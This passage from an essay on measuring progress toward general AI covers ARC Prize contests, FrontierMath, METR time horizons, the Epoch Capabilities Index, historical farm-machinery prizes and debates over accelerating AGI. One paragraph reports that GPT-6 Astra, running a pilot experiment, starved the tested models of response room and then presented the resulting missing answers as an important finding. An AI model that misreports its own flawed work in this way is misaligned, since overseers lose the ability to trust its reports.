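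These advantages come from using new tasks, not from dividing a challenge into stages, so a single contest can have all of them. A series loses some of them if it keeps the same test for two years, as the ARC Prize did with ARC-AGI-2. New tasks also make it harder to track progress, because a higher score next year could mean better programs or easier tasks. Sculley and colleagues accept this because they put robustness ahead of reproducibility, and they recommend treating each result as a measurement at one point in time.

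Another objection is that a deadline shuts out good late entries. One reply is that when Kaggle's staff combined the submissions to a contest, they got little or no improvement over the best ones, so the entrants had apparently extracted nearly everything they could from the data. That may be true of ordinary prediction contests, but not of general AI, where the winning ARC-AGI-2 score rose from 24% to 91% in the year after the 2025 contest.

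### What an annual contest misses

The offline rule that protects the tasks also excludes the strongest commercial models. When the 2025 winner scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 3 Pro had already reached 54% with an outside harness, though on a different hidden set and at a far higher cost.

This is hard to fix under Sculley and colleagues' rule on leaks. Companies generally offer their best models only over the internet, so the first test would count as a leak and make the task unusable. Organisers would need to write new tasks for every model or persuade the company to let them run it offline.

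Results from annual contests also arrive late. The best official score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 30.2% in July 2026 to 62.7% in September, but the contest results didn't come out until December. Checkpoints during the year can help only if the organisers publish the scores. The Konwinski Prize can't avoid a delay, because its security depends on a three-month wait.

A new version of a challenge also interrupts the record, as the switch to ARC-AGI-2 did. Connecting scores from the two versions requires running the same systems on both. General-purpose models suit this comparison better than contest entries, which teams often build for one version.

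### FrontierMath

Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, groups problems into stages but doesn't run them as a contest. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes 350 original problems, with 300 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 exceptionally difficult ones in Tier 4. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI has published 12 problems and uses the other 338 for testing. A model can reason and run code before it submits a short program that returns its answer, so a computer can mark the answer.

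All four FrontierMath tiers are open at once, so a model that gets almost nothing right on Tier 4 can still get an informative score on the easier problems. Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 19% on Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% on Tier 4. When one tier saturates, earlier models' scores on the next are already available.

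Tier 4 went from nearly unsolved to saturated in 14 months. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, or two or three of its 48 problems. In September 2026, the technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, missing about one problem. OpenAI rounds the score to 98%, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

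Some of the low scores recorded as models improved were imprecise. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs in which GPT-5 Pro solved six problems each time, or 13%, but eight different problems in total.

Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 4, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The corrections raised scores across the board but barely changed the rankings. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the corrected version in June. Epoch AI had also let models use ten times as much text per problem from November 2025, because many were reaching the limit. The rise from 5% to 97.6% therefore partly reflects improvements to the test, though the corrections alone could hardly explain most of it.

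Epoch AI was able to address these faults by retesting some of the older models. Correcting an error is harder for contest organisers if they find it after paying the winners.

FrontierMath also has a conflict of interest, because OpenAI funded it and has access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. If this access had helped OpenAI's models, they should do better on those 28 problems than on the 20 that Epoch AI keeps from OpenAI. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 and 55% of the 20. The difference isn't statistically significant, but it gives no sign that access raised the score.

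### Measuring AI by the length of a task

METR's time horizon measures difficulty in human working time. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, for a human expert, that an AI has an even chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to calculate it:

1. METR assembles self-contained tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), used 170.
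2. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It estimates the times for the rest.
3. The AI attempts each task six times, and reviewers check for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

If *t* is the human time and *H* the time horizon, one can write the curve as

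P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)<sup>b</sup>),

where *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With invented values of H = 4 hours and b = 1, the AI would complete 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

A time horizon of four hours refers to how long the tasks take people, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so the AI may be reliable on some and fail consistently on others. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

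METR (2026) found that the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time has fallen to about 3.6 months.

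A scale like this lets people make testable forecasts. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she predicted in January that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, when Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, she regretted the prediction. Scores on a future ARC version are much harder to forecast because nobody outside the foundation knows how difficult it will be.

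The estimates are least certain for the strongest models. Opus 4.6's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model could do most of the tasks, and few long ones were left to test it on. METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In May, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Although the scale has no maximum, the tasks only go up to a certain length, so METR has to keep adding longer ones.

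The same proportional increase in task length can bring different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely changes across tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes. Raising an AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

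Time horizons also vary greatly by subject. METR (2026) reported in a January note that they were similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, an old proposed test of general AI.

The November update added tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model with a time horizon of a week on checkable tasks may therefore still fail at much shorter tasks that require judgement.

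### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index tackles the problem of replaced tests directly. It estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together, so models don't all need to have taken the same tests. The method has three steps:

1. Epoch AI collects the scores of many models on many benchmarks, with enough overlap to connect them.
2. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is 1 / (1 + e<sup>-a(C - D)</sup>), where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply scores rise with ability.
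3. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once, and Epoch AI converts the abilities to a convenient scale.

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 140, a hard one has a difficulty of 160, and *a* is 0.1 for both. A model with an ability of 150 would score 73% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. A model with an ability of 170 would score 95% and 73%. The same 20-point gain on the index would therefore raise the score by 22 percentage points on the easy benchmark and 46 on the hard one. This invented example shows why a rise in percentage points tells you little unless you know how hard the test is.

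Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts GPT-6 Astra first on Epoch AI's index with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. The scores are not percentages, and no score on the index signifies general AI. A single number also hides differences between subjects. Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics version, but its 164 on the software version was behind Fable 5.1's 167. If Epoch AI had included more software benchmarks, Fable might have come first overall.

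### Tied on the index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch AI then compared benchmark results with its own employees' work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the models by the standards for human staff. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average, which was consistent with their similar index scores.

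The next month, the index was a worse guide. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two roughly tied on the index. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

The errors in the October round help explain how a model can do well on benchmarks and still fail at work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to respond that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models. A benchmark that supplies the experiment and scores only the answer would not reveal this mistake.

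The tasks come from one small research organisation, so the 17-point gap may not hold elsewhere, but it is large enough to show that equal benchmark results don't guarantee equal usefulness. Staged series have the same weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the provider adapter but was well behind Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's tasks. Fable also leads on ARC's standard harness, but two rankings of one pair of models could easily agree by chance.

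In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found a similar gap for time horizons. At an 80% success rate, time horizons estimated from Epoch AI's index were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. These estimates are not METR's measurements, and a company's everyday tasks need more context than METR's tasks do. Even so, the difference is a good reason not to read a time horizon as the length of job a company can hand over to AI.

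How evaluators count success matters as much here as it does for a prize threshold. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the 65% in Epoch AI's study would become 0%, because the AI's output was not good enough to accept on any task. The Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on real freelance projects, uses such a rule, counting only projects where the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best result on the index has risen from 2.5% at launch to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, partly because of better harnesses.

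Hong and colleagues also removed a chart-making task from their evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably. This keeps the evaluation focused on what AI can't yet do, but it means the average score could stay the same while AI takes over more of the work. Scores across ARC's successive versions can hide progress in the same way.

### Which does better on each criterion?

A staged series covers a wider range than a single test. Tier 4 of FrontierMath was useful for 14 months, and ARC-AGI-3 for less than six months if results with the adapter count, so a single test soon needs replacing. Releasing several levels at once, as Epoch AI did, works better than waiting for one level to saturate before releasing the next.

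Contests that use new tasks and run entries offline protect best against contamination. For commercial models, neither staged challenges nor single benchmarks have a clear advantage, because both require evaluators to send hidden tasks to the company's servers.

Scores are most comparable on a fixed benchmark, as long as its organisers retest older models after each correction. Epoch AI's index can link scores across different versions of a benchmark, but the result depends on the index's assumptions about how scores rise with ability.

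Benchmarks also give results sooner. METR usually takes one to two weeks to evaluate a model, although it doesn't test every model and had no time horizon estimate for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 in May. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year, so an annual contest is a very slow way to track the most capable models.

A single score costs much less to get from a benchmark than from a contest. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra for between $19,000 and $26,000, while its 2026 contest paid out nearly $1 million and took unpaid time from many teams. The contest also produced programs that anyone can use, so the money went toward more than measurement. For week-long tasks, a benchmark saves less, because someone still has to pay experts to do the tasks or grade the results.

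Benchmarks clearly cover the strongest systems better, but contests show more about what small teams can do with open models and little computing power. The ARC-AGI-2 contests showed that this kind of progress can be just as fast as progress among the strongest systems, and a leaderboard of commercial models would not have recorded it.

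## Do the prizes change the research they are meant to measure?

A prize gives people a reason to work on the test, so a contest can change the research it is meant to measure. Many organisers want this, since they hope to speed up research as well as measure it. But it makes the scores harder to interpret, and the extra work matters little unless it produces ideas useful beyond the test.

AI contests are too few and too recent to show what prizes do in general. British farming offers a much longer record.

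### A century of prizes for farm machinery

*Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) studied the annual shows at which the Royal Agricultural Society of England gave prizes for new machinery. Between 1839 and 1939, 15,032 inventions competed for 1,986 awards. The society usually announced its prizes a year ahead, and its engineers tested the machines in practice, for example by running reapers on a working farm at harvest time.

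Brunt and his co-authors compared the number of patents in 12 categories of machinery with the prizes on offer, and found more patents where there were prizes. Between 1856 and 1872, the society rotated the prizes on a fixed three-year schedule drawn up in 1855, from tillage and drainage to growing and harvesting crops, and then to preparing crops for market, so it could hardly have chosen areas because invention was already booming there. The effects of money and gold medals were even larger in those years.

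Brunt and colleagues found no significant tendency for inventors to switch from one kind of machine to another when the society announced a prize. Patents rose even among agricultural inventors who never entered, perhaps because they learned from the prizes which problems mattered.

On average, the prize money covered about a third of the price of one winning machine, and manufacturers complained in 1848 that even winners didn't recover their expenses. Medals had a larger effect than money, probably because the society's approval was good advertising.

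The judges also withheld a gold medal in 1877, when they decided that none of the machines entered could tie cut corn into sheaves well enough. The society kept the competition open, and an improved machine from the American manufacturer McCormick won the next year. GoodAI had intended to give its entrants a similar second chance.

Patents are an imperfect measure of invention, and only 18% of the entries led to one. Some inventors may also have timed their applications to fit the shows without inventing anything extra, although that wouldn't easily explain the rise among people who didn't exhibit. The larger problem is applying this evidence to AI. Farmers wanted a reaper that did well in the society's field, but nobody needs a program that solves puzzles with coloured grids, so work on one is useful only if the methods carry over to something else.

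### When more rivals help

A large prize attracts more entrants, but each then has less chance of winning. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, studied the effect of extra rivals using data from 9,661 software contests. Extra rivals made all competitors less inclined to exert effort, but made it more likely that someone would find an exceptionally good solution.

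Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten entrants each have a 2% chance of a breakthrough. The chance that at least one succeeds is 18%. If 100 people enter and each works half as hard, and so has a 1% chance, the chance of at least one success rises to 63%. On a routine problem, where the result depends mostly on effort, the best of the 100 might do worse than the best of the ten.

Boudreau and colleagues found roughly this pattern. Extra entrants improved the best result when it was uncertain which approach would work, and the loss of effort mattered more when the approach was clear. But the theoretical paper *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* shows that the most expert entrants may work harder when there are more of them competing, because they expect to face a better rival.

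By this reasoning, an open contest made sense for ARC in 2024, when it was unclear how to solve the puzzles. The case for one had weakened by the end of 2025. In its review of that year's contest, ARC Prize (2025) judged that reaching the 85% target was now mainly an engineering problem, while doing so efficiently still required new ideas. But nobody has measured how hard ARC entrants work, so it isn't known whether the jump to 8,466 teams in 2026 discouraged any of them.

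### Ideas that came out of the ARC contests

Test-time training was behind the winning scores of both 2024 and 2025. A neural network normally stops learning before anyone uses it. With this method, the program takes the few solved examples in a new puzzle, makes more by changes such as rotating the grids, and briefly trains the network on them before answering. It repeats this for every puzzle, so the network adapts to each puzzle's rule.

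In a refinement loop, a program proposes a rule, tests it on the solved examples, finds where the result is wrong and revises the rule. In 2025, J. Berman's entry wrote its rules in English, while E. Pang's wrote them in Python and built up a library of reusable parts, much as Katayama's agent had done in GoodAI's contest. *ARC Prize 2025* calls refinement the central theme of the year, but its broad definition includes test-time training and the long reasoning of commercial models, so the label gives little indication of which new idea caused an improvement.

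The Tiny Recursive Model is a more distinctive idea. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's paper on it won the $50,000 first prize for papers in 2025, twice what the top-scoring team received. The network has 7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers it learns), whereas large language models have billions. It keeps a draft answer and a set of internal working notes. It updates the notes several times using the puzzle and the draft, then uses them to improve the draft, and can repeat this process up to 16 times. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

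Tufa Labs built The Duck, the agent that won the milestone prize in June 2026, for the games of ARC-AGI-3. It treats a game as a programming problem. A language model receives the state of the game as Python variables, writes and runs short programs to examine it, takes an action and looks at the result. It can view the board as a picture or as raw symbols, or zoom in on one region. The software discards the oldest messages so that a long game doesn't overflow the model's memory.

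Frieder's *No Silver Bullets* describes a more elaborate system. On the grid puzzles, several agents separately write and test programs, and another inspects their solutions and revises the answers. On the games, each agent tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts. Much of the work went into fitting a very large model onto the contest's hardware by removing parts of the model and storing its remaining numbers less precisely. Frieder concludes that the high scores came from many complementary choices rather than any single component.

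Entrants build on one another's work. NVIDIA's winning 2025 entry extended the 2024 winner's method and included components based on the Tiny Recursive Model. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) combined NVIDIA's program with their own AlexNot, which searches for rules without a neural network. The combination scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), another paper on ARC-AGI-2, thanks the 2025 winners for releasing their code and trained network. These examples are good evidence that the publication requirement is working.

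The ARC Prize contest may have done more to test, combine and publicise methods than to inspire them. The Tiny Recursive Model built on an earlier network, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, and ARC Prize notes that The Duck works much like an existing program, the Duke Harness.

Some of the methods were also fairly specific to one version of the test. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) compares seven systems tested on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. All did worse on the second, losing between 23% and 77% of their score. Part of the drop is due to harder puzzles, since the average person's score also fell by 21%, from 76% to 60%. The system that lost 77% came from MindsAI, the top scorer of 2024.

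### Better ideas or better models?

According to ARC Prize, Tufa Labs said its gains came from better base models, which others had built, and from letting the model see images. Hand-made tools hurt performance, and the model did better when it improvised.

Better models don't fully explain higher scores, because entries using the same model can score very differently. The program in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* and Frieder's system both used the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and had nine hours on one graphics processor, but the first scored 16.53% on ARC-AGI-3 and the second 75.56%. Frieder retrained the model as well as building software around it, so the gap isn't due to software alone, but it still reflects the entrants' work.

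Better models still matter a lot. In June, The Duck scored 1.21% with a smaller, older Qwen model. Tufa Labs won in December with 72.56%, although it may have changed its program as well as the model.

*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) allows a slightly cleaner comparison because it reports results for two commercial models with similar software on the public games. GPT-5.5 scored 50.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1%. The paper attributes the difference between Sol's 85.1% and its 13.3% on the official setup to the software. This exaggerates the software's contribution, since OpenAI's two settings had already raised Sol's score to 38.3%, but the remaining increase is still large. The software was also fairly simple. One agent with 50 lines of guidance replaced an earlier design with six specialised agents and thousands of lines of code.

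The 2026 network with 76 million parameters shows roughly how far entrants could get on ARC-AGI-2 without a large pre-trained model. It beat the 2025 winner's score but reached less than half of the 2026 winner's. The scores come from different sets of puzzles, but they suggest that most of the year's improvement depended on models that other organisations had paid to train. An ARC score therefore measures progress in open models as well as the entrants' ingenuity. To separate the two, the organisers would have to rerun old programs with new models and new programs with old ones.

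### What can the money buy?

These prizes are tiny by the standards of leading AI companies. ARC Prize offered $2 million in 2026 and paid out nearly $1 million, or about $118 per team. The Duck won $25,000 in June, slightly less than the $26,000 it cost ARC Prize to test GPT-6 Astra once on the standard setup. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, $2 million would cover about three researchers' AI use for a year, excluding their salaries and model training.

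GoodAI's planned $5 million was a much larger commitment for its sponsor. Rosa had funded the entire company, which then had a team of 20 researchers, with $10 million.

A prize of this size can fund many cheap attempts and lead winners to publish code they might otherwise keep private, but it can't pay for a new frontier model or even for most of the entrants' time. As with the farm prizes, recognition is probably a large part of the reward.

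Publicity can also influence people who never compete for the money. In 2024 ARC Prize said it knew of at least seven well-funded startups that had shifted their priorities to ARC-AGI, and had heard from several large companies that had started internal projects. The organisers didn't name the companies, and have an interest in showing that their contest matters. If the account is right, the prize influenced research budgets far larger than its own. But the startups would have given up other work to make the shift, so part of the effect would be the kind of redirection that Brunt and colleagues didn't find in farming.

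### How attention affects the test

The same attention makes the test less reliable. By 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI were all reporting ARC scores when they released models, which gave them a reason to train for it. The contest also makes such training easier. NVIDIA's winning entry relied heavily on artificial puzzles, and prizewinners have to publish their code, so anyone can learn how to prepare a model for ARC.

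ARC Prize nevertheless argues that people who want to drive progress make the most useful benchmarks, because they study the technology closely, point out its flaws and revise their tests every year. Its record partly supports this, since it published signs of ARC data in Gemini's reasoning and replaced the test. But a new prize starts the same process again. The organisers could measure progress more cleanly with a second test that has different kinds of tasks, no prize and no public examples, and use it to check whether gains in the contest carry over.

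### The objection to speeding up general AI

Rosa wrote in 2017 that GoodAI wanted to develop general AI "as fast as possible", and ARC Prize lists "Accelerate the discovery of AGI" among its goals for 2026. If general AI could be dangerous and nobody yet knows how to control it reliably, speeding it up is a strange goal, because every contest that succeeded would leave less time to work on safety. GoodAI was aware of the danger of haste and devoted the second round of its challenge to the AI race.

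The objection has become harder to dismiss, because people at the leading companies now share the underlying worry. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed that governments be able to block risky training and that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

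These proposals are about the most powerful models and would hardly affect a team running a compressed open model on one processor. The contests' methods may still reach the large companies, as *ARC Prize 2025* predicts.

One reply from the organisers is that they want to accelerate *open* research. ARC Prize describes its primary mission as making the best solutions freely available to the research community. If general AI will arrive anyway, it may be better for many people to understand it than for only a few companies to. But those companies can read the published code too, and they have far more computing power to use it with. And if a published method turns out to be dangerous, nobody can withdraw it.

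Wider participation is a better defence if it leads to different kinds of AI. Rosa hoped that outsiders would diversify research, and AlexNot is a good example of what he might have meant. Case and Danger say people can read all of its reasoning, which should make it easier to check than a neural network. But AlexNot scored only 13.33% by itself on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and the strongest entries described so far rely on the same few families of open models.

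The organisers also say that their tests give early notice of important changes. ARC Prize credits ARC-AGI-1 with pinpointing the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, when o3's score jumped. This is useful because governments and safety researchers can't respond to a change they haven't noticed. But o3 was not a contest entry, and the foundation could have tested it without offering a prize, so early notice is a much stronger reason to have the benchmark than to run the contest.

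No one knows how much the contests have sped up progress toward general AI. The effect is probably small, because the leading companies spend far more and were already moving quickly. A small effect weakens the objection that the contests are dangerous because they speed up AGI, but it weakens the organisers' case that they accelerate its discovery just as much.

The farm prizes seem to have drawn inventors' attention to particular problems, and an AI contest could draw researchers' attention to safety instead of capability. For instance, the AIMO Interpretability Challenge rewards entrants for predicting when a model will fail, which could help people check AI systems without necessarily making them more capable.

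## Do milestones make a usable roadmap to general AI?

A prize can draw researchers toward a problem, but someone first has to choose the problem. A roadmap is one way to choose. Including planning on a roadmap involves a stronger claim than designing a test of planning, because the roadmap is wrong if a system can become general without planning.

Participants in the 2009 workshop on AGI acknowledged that they began with "neither a well defined starting point nor a commonly agreed upon target result" (quoted in Adjodah and Hadley, 2015, *Measuring the Progress of AI*).

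### The case for a roadmap

Milestones break a vague goal into manageable problems. A researcher told to build general AI may not know where to begin, but could start on a program that learns its third task faster because it has learned two others. Baroni and colleagues thought most AI research stayed narrow largely because nobody had an objective way to measure progress toward anything broader. They also warned that pooling existing applications would only make "a ragtag collection of benchmarks" without a unified goal, so the milestones have to come from some overall idea of general AI.

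Shared milestones also coordinate people who don't work together. GoodAI could build its contest on Facebook's software because the two groups had settled on similar tasks, and ARC Prize said that several startups had changed their priorities to work on its puzzles. But a badly chosen milestone wastes more effort if everyone follows it. If groups work on different problems, at least one group may have chosen the right problem.

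Milestones help forecasters by giving them events they can check. For example, an olympiad jury's score determines whether an AI has reached the gold medal threshold, while people can argue indefinitely about whether an AI is general.

Governments and companies can use milestones as notice that something has changed, provided they have decided in advance how to respond. OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, include capability thresholds. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company found preliminary evidence on 7 August that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and restricted the model to more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power it allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Similar work on other models increased and made up about 85% of the difference, so the threshold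 changed how OpenAI handled one model without much reducing its overall use of computing.

Nobody had made such a plan for the Turing test, although it had been a famous milestone for decades. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) describes the popular version of the test "whooshing by" while daily life went on much as before.

ARC Prize claims more for its own milestones, saying that the earlier ARC tests "predicted and tracked" breakthroughs such as reasoning models. The tests did track those breakthroughs, but they were of little use for prediction because no one could tell from the puzzles when a model would solve them.

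### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus accused AI researchers of treating each early success as a step on a continuous path to human-level AI. He called this the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon, when climbing could bring the monkey slightly closer but never get it there.

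The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived the argument in 2021. Her examples of supposed first steps included the chess computer Deep Blue and the language model GPT-3. Deep Blue relied on fast search and hand-tuned rules for judging chess positions, and contributed little to today's general-purpose systems. GPT-3 led directly to models that now write most of their makers' code and prove new theorems. Dreyfus and Mitchell were right that an early success doesn't guarantee later ones, but some early successes do lead to major advances.

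The best reply to them is that a milestone can be good evidence of progress if there is also some reason to think the method will keep working on harder tasks. There was some evidence of this kind for language models by 2020, when OpenAI researchers showed that the models' errors in predicting text fell smoothly with more data, computing power and parameters. Test scores alone would not have shown that GPT-3's method was more likely than Deep Blue's to keep working on harder tasks. But the trend covered only text prediction, and it left open whether better prediction would bring general ability.

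When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in 2026, The Decoder reported that a growing number of AI researchers considered language models a dead end and wanted new architectures. Their view is hard to assess unless they name something these models won't be able to do. Models have now solved most of ARC's puzzles, which once looked like a good candidate because language models barely improved on them for four years.

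### When abilities only work together

Goertzel and Wigmore raised a different objection, that abilities may become useful only in combination. If so, a system could be most of the way to general AI and still do badly on every partial test.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of this, even though their own scale adds up scores for ten abilities. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its performance. They warn that a system with 90% on their scale but zero for storing long-term memories would have a form of amnesia, which the total would not show. Multiplying the ten scores would overcorrect, because a single zero would make the result zero, as it would have for GPT-5.

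The strong form of Goertzel and Wigmore's hypothesis fails largely because systems can compensate for abilities they lack. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". For example, a model that can't store new memories can keep an entire codebase in the text it is working on, and a model that misremembers facts can search for them. But these workarounds are inefficient, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect that long texts will not adequately replace memory in tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. A weaker hypothesis may therefore still be true, that a missing ability does little harm on short tasks but a great deal on long ones.

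The makers of a roadmap can allow for this by including tasks that need several abilities at once. Understanding a film, for instance, takes vision, hearing and working memory. But failing such a task doesn't show which ability was missing, so the roadmap also needs separate tests of each ability.

### Moving goalposts

On 6 September 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that "AGI has arrived", referring to GPT-6 Astra. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* criticises both men. It calls Huang's claim closer to marketing than measurement and accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped write the definition of AGI that Hendrycks and colleagues published, but he now used ten requirements from a bet,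 some of which sound more like superintelligence.

Marcus's ten requirements appear to be those of a bet he made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage in December 2024, long before Astra and before the paper with the definition. He was inconsistent in using two standards, but he didn't invent the harder one, the ten requirements, after a machine had met the easier one. The paper scores only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it doesn't show whether Astra meets its definition.

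Critics are sometimes right to move the goalposts after a machine passes a milestone. A language model reached 90% on the Winograd sentences partly through word associations, so it would have been a mistake to conclude that machines had common sense. The accusation of moving the goalposts is fair when people reject a milestone only because a machine has passed it. Critics can guard against that accusation by writing down beforehand what a pass would and wouldn't show. The ARC Prize Foundation does something similar by describing each version of its test as a measure of the gap that remains at the time.

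Companies can also change the goal. On the same day as Huang's post, OpenAI wrote about recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI. The programmer Willison (2026) said he thought this was the company's "new AGI".

### Did gradual learning have to come first?

GoodAI's roadmap is a useful test case because its first milestone was gradual learning, and developers later built today's general-purpose systems without solving that first. They trained networks to predict enormous amounts of text, then trained them further on feedback and on problems with checkable answers.

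This refutes the idea that a system needs gradual learning before it can become broadly capable, but not Rosa's reason for starting there, which was efficiency. The companies took the inefficient route, and it worked because they could afford the data and computing power. Baroni and colleagues had conjectured that the methods of 2017 couldn't master their letter patterns without astronomical numbers of examples. Language models can now follow such instructions easily, but only after training on an astronomical amount of text.

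It is less clear whether AI has since reached the milestone. Rosa described gradual learning as a combination of abilities, including compositional learning, learning to learn, transfer between tasks, lifelong learning and learning without forgetting. Current models have some of these. Astra, for example, could work out the rules of an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game and apply them on later levels. But such a model normally learns by rereading its earlier moves and reasoning, while its parameters stay fixed. That is why OpenAI could raise GPT-5.6's score so much by letting it keep its reasoning and summarise long conversations. When a conversation ends, the model loses what it learned unless some software has saved it.

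A model of this kind can fail one of GoodAI's two formal conditions while fully passing the other. If it does each task in a new conversation and keeps no notes, it will need as many steps for task 3 after tasks 1 and 2 as it would without them, so it fails the condition for gradual learning. It passes the condition against forgetting because it has retained nothing that a later task could overwrite. In one long conversation, it can also pass the condition for gradual learning. With a good file of notes, it might pass both over several weeks, but part of the skill would then be in the file. Rosa described gradual learning as a property of the model's architecture, so this counts only if it can instead be a property of the whole system.

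The ARC contest entries that use test-time training come closer in one respect, because they change their parameters after the main training. But they adapt to one puzzle at a time and don't accumulate skills across puzzles.

Baroni and colleagues wanted a machine to learn continuously, without separate training and testing phases. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-5 still couldn't do this. One of their sample questions is about the main conflict in a film the user showed the model the previous weekend, and GPT-5 scored zero for this kind of memory. They list continual learning among the remaining barriers to AGI.

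GoodAI therefore seems to have identified a real gap but placed it too early in its roadmap. Learning that accumulates over weeks is still an open problem, even though AI has mastered many things that GoodAI expected to come later. Anyone who followed the roadmap strictly would have postponed work on language, which turned out to be the most productive place to start. The Facebook team did better by putting language near the beginning, although it planned to teach its machine through rewards and simple lessons and did not foresee the effect of training on huge amounts of text.

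### Levels, profiles and percentages

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoided the problem of ordering abilities by ranking performance instead. Their levels of AGI compare a system with people on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills:

| Level | Performance required |
| --- | --- |
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
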